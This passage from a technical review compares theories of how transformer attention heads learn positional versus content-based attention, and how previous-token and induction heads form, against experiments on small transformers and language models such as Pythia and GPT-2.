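In the fifth regime, the head switches from position to content within a single run. It first aligns itself with $p$, because the loss falls most steeply in that direction. It then reaches a region where the loss is almost flat but has no minimum, and stays there for a long time before turning towards $w_\star$. The turning point in the published simulation is slightly off because of numerical errors in the computed loss surface.

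Arnaboldi and colleagues tested the transition at $a=1$ with 64 SGD runs for each value of $\omega$, at $d=1{,}000$. The share of runs that ended at the semantic minimum fell gradually around the predicted value of $\omega$. At $\omega=0.67$, most runs ended at the local minimum and some reached the global one. The figure's caption calls the local minimum semantic, but this must be a slip, since the same caption also identifies it as positional. The change was even more gradual at $d=100$.

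The transition is gradual because the two overlaps grow at similar rates. At $\omega=0.67$ the semantic overlap grows at 82% of the speed of the positional one. If both start equal, then by the time the positional overlap is of order one, the semantic overlap is $d^{-0.09}$ times as large, which is 0.53 at $d=1{,}000$ and 0.28 at $d=1{,}000{,}000$. A run whose random start favours content can therefore end at the semantic minimum, and the transition sharpens very slowly as $d$ grows.

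### A target without a sharp transition

The sharp transition depends on how the target combines position and content. Arnaboldi and colleagues describe a variant in which the target is itself a single softmax head with position vectors, and its weight vector is

$$w_\star=\sqrt{1-\omega^2}\;w_s+\omega\sqrt d\;p_\star .$$

Here $w_s$ is a content direction orthogonal to the position direction $p_\star$. In this case the global minimum moves smoothly from semantic to positional as $\omega$ increases. The paper states this without a detailed analysis or experiments, but the reason is simple if the model has the same position vectors as the target. Setting $w=w_\star$ then gives zero loss for every $\omega$, with overlaps $\theta=\sqrt{1-\omega^2}$ and $m=\omega$, so a single solution can combine semantic and positional attention.

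The mixed target adds position and content after the softmax, and no single head can reproduce the sum. The best approximation must therefore favour one part over the other. Two heads whose outputs are added could each reproduce one part, so the transition occurs partly because the model has only one head.

### Attention matrices of high rank

A rank-one score matrix compares tokens along a single direction. Attention heads in practice compare them along many, and the number often grows with the embedding dimension. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, introduced a class of models for this case. The output depends on the tokens only through the quantities

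$$\frac{x_i^\top S\,x_j}{\sqrt d},$$

where $S$ is a $d\times d$ score matrix whose rank is proportional to $d$. Since $S$ has about $d^2$ unknown entries, the relevant sample complexity is $n/d^2$ instead of $n/d$. Boncoraglio and colleagues use the replica method to calculate the lowest error that any algorithm could reach if it knew how the data arose but not the weights. They find sharp thresholds in this error as well. In their experiments, an averaged version of gradient descent came close to it.

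*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) analyses how SGD trains such matrices. If no single direction dominates $S$, the quantities above become jointly Gaussian for large $d$. The population loss then depends on a finite set of order parameters, such as $\mathrm{Tr}(S)/\sqrt d$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(SS_\star)/d$, where $S_\star$ is the target's matrix. This also holds for attention-only transformers with a fixed number of layers and heads.

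But these order parameters are not enough to follow training. With tied queries and keys, $S=WW^\top$, and a gradient step on $W$ changes $S$ in proportion to $GS+SG$, where $G$ is a combination of $S$ and $S_\star$. The change in $\mathrm{Tr}(SS_\star)$ then depends on $\mathrm{Tr}(S^2S_\star)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(SS_\star^2)$, whose changes depend on traces of products of four matrices, and so on without end. Rank-one models avoid this problem, and Arnaboldi and colleagues can follow their training with the overlaps alone. Xu and colleagues prove that cutting off this sequence of traces causes an error that shrinks exponentially with the length kept. In their simulations with two tokens, softmax attention and $d=400$, their predictions matched SGD more closely as they kept more terms.

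How the model represents $S$ also affects whether it can leave a random start:

- With tied weights, $WW^\top$ has a positive trace, so $S$ always contains a multiple of the identity matrix. If we write this part as $tI$, the term $SS_\star+S_\star S$ in the update contains $2tS_\star$, which points straight at the target. Under a mild condition on the loss, training develops a noticeable overlap after about $d^2\log d$ samples.
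- With separate matrices for queries and keys, $S=UV^\top$, and the average score first adjusts quickly while the overlap with the target barely changes. Training then develops an overlap after about $d^2\log d$ samples only if the gradient towards the target is non-zero once this adjustment is complete.
- If SGD trains the entries of $S$ directly, it can remain stuck for longer than that. In simulations with quadratic and cubic activations at $d=400$, tied weights recovered the target while direct training showed almost no progress.

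At $d=400$, $d^2\log d$ is about 960,000, while $d\log^2d$, the scale for a rank-one head with exponent 2, is about 14,000. The theorems assume small step sizes and sufficiently strong weight decay, although the simulations stayed stable without weight decay. The theorems cover the query and key matrices but not the training of value matrices in a deep network.

Xu and colleagues' main analysis uses mean-zero tokens without position vectors, so it does not show whether the competition between positional and semantic attention has the same outcome at high rank. A high-rank matrix could store both a position–position part and a token–token part. But a single softmax would multiply their effects on the attention weights, so even a head with this matrix could not exactly match a target that adds a semantic and a positional attention matrix.

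## How the predictions fare in standard transformers and language models

Most of the results so far come from networks with fixed or one-hot embeddings, a single score matrix per head, plain gradient descent and artificial data. Language models usually have none of these simplifications. Some experiments remove them one or two at a time, and others measure ordinary language models during training.

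### Learned embeddings and separate query and key matrices

Gibson and colleagues restored several standard parts to the reduced model they had used to estimate the plateau. They gave the embeddings, queries, keys and values each a separate trainable matrix, used a feed-forward network with two hidden layers to produce the prediction, and trained all the parts together. The first layer still wrote its output into separate coordinates, and the model had no normalisation and no feed-forward layer between the attention layers.

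In this network the match strength $\beta$ is no longer a single weight. It comes from a product of five matrices: the embedding matrix, which appears twice, the first layer's value matrix, and the second layer's query and key matrices. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta}\sum_w\Big(\frac{\partial\beta}{\partial w}\Big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all entries $w$ of these matrices. The context length $N$ affects only the factor in front of the sum, so the wait should still grow like $N/\log N$, with a different constant.

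With relative position biases and SGD, the measured times followed this curve when the network trained only on the last prediction. When it trained on every position, the trend was consistent with the predicted $N/(\log N)^2$. Each point averages three runs. The fitted curves had a free offset and a free scale, so the data support the shape of the growth but don't test the predicted constant.

The growth laws for $\beta$ and for the previous-token bias $\delta$ were less robust. With large starting weights, $\beta$ grew faster but still roughly linearly, while $\delta$ grew quadratically even on the unaltered data, because its coupling to $\beta$ outweighed the direct push. With small starting weights, neither followed the simple laws, because the gradient of each matrix contains the other four as factors, so small matrices slow each other's growth.

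### Adam and rotary encodings

Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the root of its average square. If the gradient has mean $m$ and noise of standard deviation $s$, the average step is roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+s^2}} .$$

When the noise is small, the step has size $\eta$ however small the gradient is, so the wait no longer grows as the gradient shrinks with $N$. When the noise dominates, the step is proportional to $m$, so the wait depends on $N$ again.

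Gibson and colleagues saw both cases with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. When the network trained on every position, the wait was about the same for all context lengths. When it trained only on the last prediction, a batch of 64 sequences gave only 64 predictions, and the wait still depended on $N$. They attribute this dependence to sampling noise.

The predicted scaling failed with rotary encodings, which have no separate parameter for offset one. Many language models combine AdamW with rotary encodings, so there is little reason to expect the $N/\log N$ law to hold for those models.

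### A copy head in a twelve-layer model

Rotary models do learn previous-token heads. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained 12-layer rotary models with 127 million parameters on natural text, using AdamW, and took apart one that had seen 100 million words of English. On random tokens, its two previous-token heads gave the preceding token 99% and 96% of their attention. Their queries and keys were 97–98% constant across tokens, so these heads are almost purely positional, as most of the theory assumes. Removing both of them lowered one induction head's prefix-matching score from 0.70 to 0.01. (This score is the average attention that a repeated token gives to the token that followed its first occurrence.)

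The two copy heads were in the second and fifth layers. They build their queries and keys from a vector that the first layer's feed-forward network writes nearly identically at every position. Since the queries and keys barely depend on the token, the rotary encoding acts much like a relative bias made of cosines. The coordinate pairs that rotate fast make the score peak at a distance of one. The slow pairs barely rotate over short distances and add nearly the same negative amount to every score. This amount would cancel in the softmax if it were the same for all keys, but the strength of the shared vector varies between positions, and every score scales with it. The negative part keeps a distant key with an unusually strong vector from outscoring the previous token. Removing the fast pairs from the stronger head lowered its previous-token attention from 0.99 to 0.08, while removing the slow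 pairs lowered it to 0.75.

When Fittschen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward output with its average, the copy head still worked, but it stopped working when they set the output to zero. So this model had to learn a shared vector before it could learn a previous-token head. The gradient analyses with relative biases do not include this step.

Which heads become previous-token and induction heads also varies between runs. Three runs that started from the same transformer weights, but with different embeddings, tokenizers and data order, had none of these heads in common. This fits the analyses in which small early differences determine which head learns what, though those analyses cannot be used to predict which head will learn each role.

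### The sudden change in language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, first observed that induction heads form suddenly during language-model training. They followed 34 transformers with one to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. In all models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the training loss had a visible bump, and the gap between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

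The need for two layers and the abruptness agree with the theory. The timing is known less precisely than the window implies, because each model was trained only once, models trained on the same dataset saw the texts in the same order, and the larger models had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots, mostly taken each time the step count doubled.

One of their experiments comes close to testing the role of the copy head. They changed the architecture so that each key already contained some of the previous one:

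$$k_j\;\leftarrow\;\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

with a trainable number $\alpha$ for each head and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. The plateau theory of Gibson and colleagues implies the same direction. If the previous token made up a fixed share of what each position copies from the start, the push on $\beta$ would not shrink with $N$ at all. All the models in this comparison had the same context length, so that stronger prediction remains untested.

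Fittschen and colleagues found related evidence by transplanting parts of their trained model into a randomly initialised model, which they then trained on 30 million words. The table shows what share of the full benefit each transplant recovered, where the full benefit is that of starting from the whole trained model with new embeddings.

| Transplanted parts | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
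| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and all six circuit heads | 79% |

Without the previous-token heads, the induction heads helped barely more than random heads. This fits the idea that matching is hard to learn while the copies are missing, but it doesn't directly measure the speed of learning, because transplanted induction heads have nothing to match until copies exist. A circuit built by hand from the trained model's statistics, without using its weights, recovered the full benefit. The benefit shrank once ordinary models had formed their own circuit, and after 300 million words even the whole trained model gave an advantage of only about 1%.

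Transformers can also perform induction without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that in GPT-2, an earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position vector, which the induction head then shifts forward by one place. The theories of parent selection do not cover this circuit.

### Which head forms first

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) measures when each of the two kinds of head forms in a two-layer language model. It tracks how flat the loss is around the current weights, divides training into stages at the points where this measure plateaus, and then checks what changed in each stage.

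| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approach the fixed token-pair frequencies of the training text |
| 900–6,500 | Position embeddings become useful; the model learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token attention rises in two first-layer heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Previous-token attention rises further; two second-layer heads become induction heads |

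The same four stages appeared in five runs with different random seeds. The models learned fixed token pairs first, as in Bietti and colleagues' experiments and derivation.

The order in which the heads appear does not necessarily contradict the theory, because attention patterns can change in a different order from the weights behind them. Bietti and colleagues derive the second-layer match before the copy head, and in Gibson and colleagues' model $\beta$ grows faster than $\delta$. Suppose the first layer still attends uniformly and the second layer already has $\beta=5$. At position 100, one extra occurrence of the current token changes the match score by $5/100$, which raises the attention weight by only 5%. Once the first layer copies the previous token perfectly, the same $\beta$ raises the attention weight 148-fold. A prefix-matching score would therefore rise after the copy head forms,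 even if the match weights had grown first.

Measurements of the weights support this, but not conclusively. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that later became induction heads began to read from the part of the residual stream that the future previous-token heads write to, before their attention patterns changed. However, by then some first-layer heads had already begun to attend slightly more to the previous token.

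Real circuits also contain parts that the reduced models don't need. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which studies the same two-layer model, describes an induction circuit with two previous-token heads, two induction heads, and a head that attends to the current token. Fittschen and colleagues found three current-token heads in the first layer of their model. A disentangled transformer doesn't need such heads because it keeps each token's own vector in separate coordinates.

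Induction heads also don't necessarily stay strong. In the causal-graph theorem, the match strength keeps growing throughout the part of training that the proof covers. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) examined a language model in which 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% early in training, and many heads then declined from their peaks.

### A formula for the time of formation

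To find their equation for when induction heads appear, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size $B$ from 4 to 512 sequences and the context size $C$ from 4 to 2,048 tokens, and they also used saved checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. A regression on 35 models, in which model size had no significant effect, gave the number of updates before induction heads formed as

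$$U\approx\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}} .$$

The predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. The paper also gives the constant in the numerator as 750,000, but $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000.

Two other papers allow a rough outside check. Fittschen and colleagues used batches of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula predicts formation after 39 million tokens, or 50 million with the larger constant. Their ordinary models formed induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words, or 21 to 42 million tokens. For the models of Olsson and colleagues, with contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, the formula predicts formation after 0.4 to 0.5 billion tokens, which is at least five times too early. One possible reason is that the formula does not include the learning rate, which in their smaller models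 was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens.

According to the formula, doubling the context reduces the number of updates by 35% but increases the number of tokens by 30%. The plateau theories instead predict more updates for longer contexts, at least under plain gradient descent, and Zucchet and colleagues had found later formation with longer contexts in an associative-recall task. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They say that a longer stretch of text contains more repeated pairs, while extra length in the associative-recall task mainly adds distractors.

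Gradient noise may also contribute. According to the expression for Adam's step above, the wait would not depend on batch size without noise, and would fall like $B^{-0.5}$ if noise dominated. The fitted exponent of −0.37 is between the two. Longer contexts also reduce noise because they add predictions. But the fitted exponent for context length, −0.62, is steeper than noise alone would give if those predictions were independent, so repetition may also have an effect.

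Reducing the number of repeated pairs in the text, with batch and context size fixed, produced weaker induction heads but did not delay their onset. In the theory of Musat and colleagues, repetition increases the gradient of the induction head, so under plain gradient descent, less repetition should delay the onset.

Aoyama and colleagues then trained 50 models on sequences sampled from natural token-pair statistics, separately setting how often a token with a known successor recurs (frequency) and how often the same successor follows it again (reliability). Induction heads formed at 10% frequency for every tested reliability above 10%, but they did not form at 10% reliability for any tested frequency. For example, a model trained with 10% frequency and 70% reliability learned an induction head, but one trained with 70% frequency and 10% reliability did not, even though repeated pairs made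 up 7% of the tokens in both.

The Markov-chain theory suggests a reason for this asymmetry. The push towards matching contains squared transition probabilities, so it should be roughly proportional to frequency times the square of reliability, which is 0.049 for the first model and 0.007 for the second. The theory does not explain why there is a threshold below which no head forms within a billion tokens.

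In fully synthetic data where successive tokens were otherwise independent, the prefix-matching score showed no induction heads, even with both values at 90%, though other measures suggested some. Near the threshold, at values of 10% and 30%, heads formed only when the data had both the skewed token frequencies of natural language and groups of tokens that behave alike. Most of the theory uses uniform priors, which exclude both features.

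### A theory of early training on natural text

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of an artificial data source. It analyses an attention-only transformer of any fixed depth with relative position biases, trained on an arbitrary body of text. All layers train together by gradient descent, starting from zero or very small random weights. The tokens are still one-hot vectors, and each layer has a single score matrix.

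The analysis keeps only the leading term of each weight's growth. With $\tau$ for the number of steps times the step size, and after more than a few steps, these terms are

$$O\approx\tau\bar B,\qquad V\approx\frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top,\qquad A\approx\frac{\tau^4}{8}\,\bar Q,\qquad r\approx\frac{\tau^4}{8}\,\bar\Delta .$$

$O$ is the output matrix, $V$ a value matrix, $A$ a token–token score matrix and $r$ the vector of position biases. The powers of $\tau$ follow from what each gradient contains. $O$ has a gradient from the start. The gradient of $V$ depends on $O$, so $V$ grows at a rate proportional to $\tau$ and its size is proportional to $\tau^2$. Attention affects the prediction only through $V$ and $O$ together, so it changes at a rate proportional to $\tau^3$.

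The remaining factors are statistics of the text. $\bar B$ measures how much more often token $s'$ follows token $s$ than it would if all $S$ tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely to come next, with entries $P(s)\big(P(s'\mid s)-1/S\big)$. $\bar\Phi$ measures how common each token is in the text before another token, relative to its average frequency. In children's stories, it links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". The product $\bar B^\top\bar B$ links tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "red" and "yellow".

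The attention terms combine all three. An earlier token gets a high score for a given next token if it is common in the contexts of words interchangeable with that next token. Averaging these scores over pairs of current and earlier tokens gives $\bar Q$, and averaging them by distance gives $\bar\Delta$. A distance therefore gains weight if tokens that far back tend to help predict the next token. This resembles the rule that selects a parent, but here position and content grow at the same rate, and the weights need not peak at a distance of one.

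The leading terms are also the same in every layer. An induction circuit needs different weights in its copying layer and its matching layer, so this approximation describes training before the circuit forms.

The theorem covers only a very short period of training, such as five steps for a three-layer model with 200-token sequences and a step size of 0.005. After those five steps, the coefficient of $\bar Q$ is about $2\times10^{-8}$, while the error bound for the attention weights is $2.5\times10^{-5}$. The entries of $\bar Q$ are averages of small numbers, so the bound alone can hardly show that the predicted term dominates, and experiments provide stronger evidence.

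Im and colleagues trained a model with these settings on simple stories, using a vocabulary of 3,000 words. Over 100 epochs, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights never fell below 0.998 for the output, value and attention matrices. With a step size ten times larger, the similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so these results don't test the powers of $\tau$. The figures for the smaller step size exclude the position biases.

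Pythia-1.4B is a 24-layer language model with several heads per layer and feed-forward layers, so the comparison has to be less direct. It used single tokens as inputs and compared the correlations between tokens in the model with the predicted ones. Early in training, the two agreed strongly in all layers, except for attention in the first layer. The weights later drifted from the prediction, starting with the earlier layers, and heads began to differ from one another soonest in the middle of the network. Because each input was a single token, the comparison provides no information about attention to tokens at a particular distance.

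### The predictions side by side

No language-model experiment has yet tested the data threshold for copying. Checkpoints from a single run cannot separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. A test would need models trained to completion on datasets of different sizes, with previous-token attention measured in each.

| Prediction | Evidence outside the simplified models | Status |
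|---|---|---|
| The copy head finds the parent | Small transformers with random embeddings and a feed-forward layer recover the causal graph; language models learn heads that attend one place back | Confirmed only in kind, since text has no known parent |
| Fixed token pairs come before prediction from context | Separate stages in a two-layer language model | Confirmed only in kind |
| The second-layer match starts to grow before the copy head | Attention patterns change in the opposite order, but do not reveal the order of the weights | Untested |
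| The wait grows like $N/\log N$, or $N/(\log N)^2$ when training on every position | Learned embeddings, relative biases and SGD (Gibson and colleagues) | Scaling confirmed quantitatively |
| The same law with other training methods | Constant wait with AdamW when training on every position; no fit with rotary encodings (Gibson and colleagues) | Contradicted |
| Longer contexts need more updates in language models | Fewer updates (Aoyama and colleagues) | Contradicted |
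| Early attention scores between tokens follow corpus statistics | Cosine similarity above 0.999 in a small model; strong early agreement in most of Pythia-1.4B (Im and colleagues) | Direction confirmed quantitatively in the small model, in kind in Pythia |
| Copying appears above a threshold amount of data | None | Untested |
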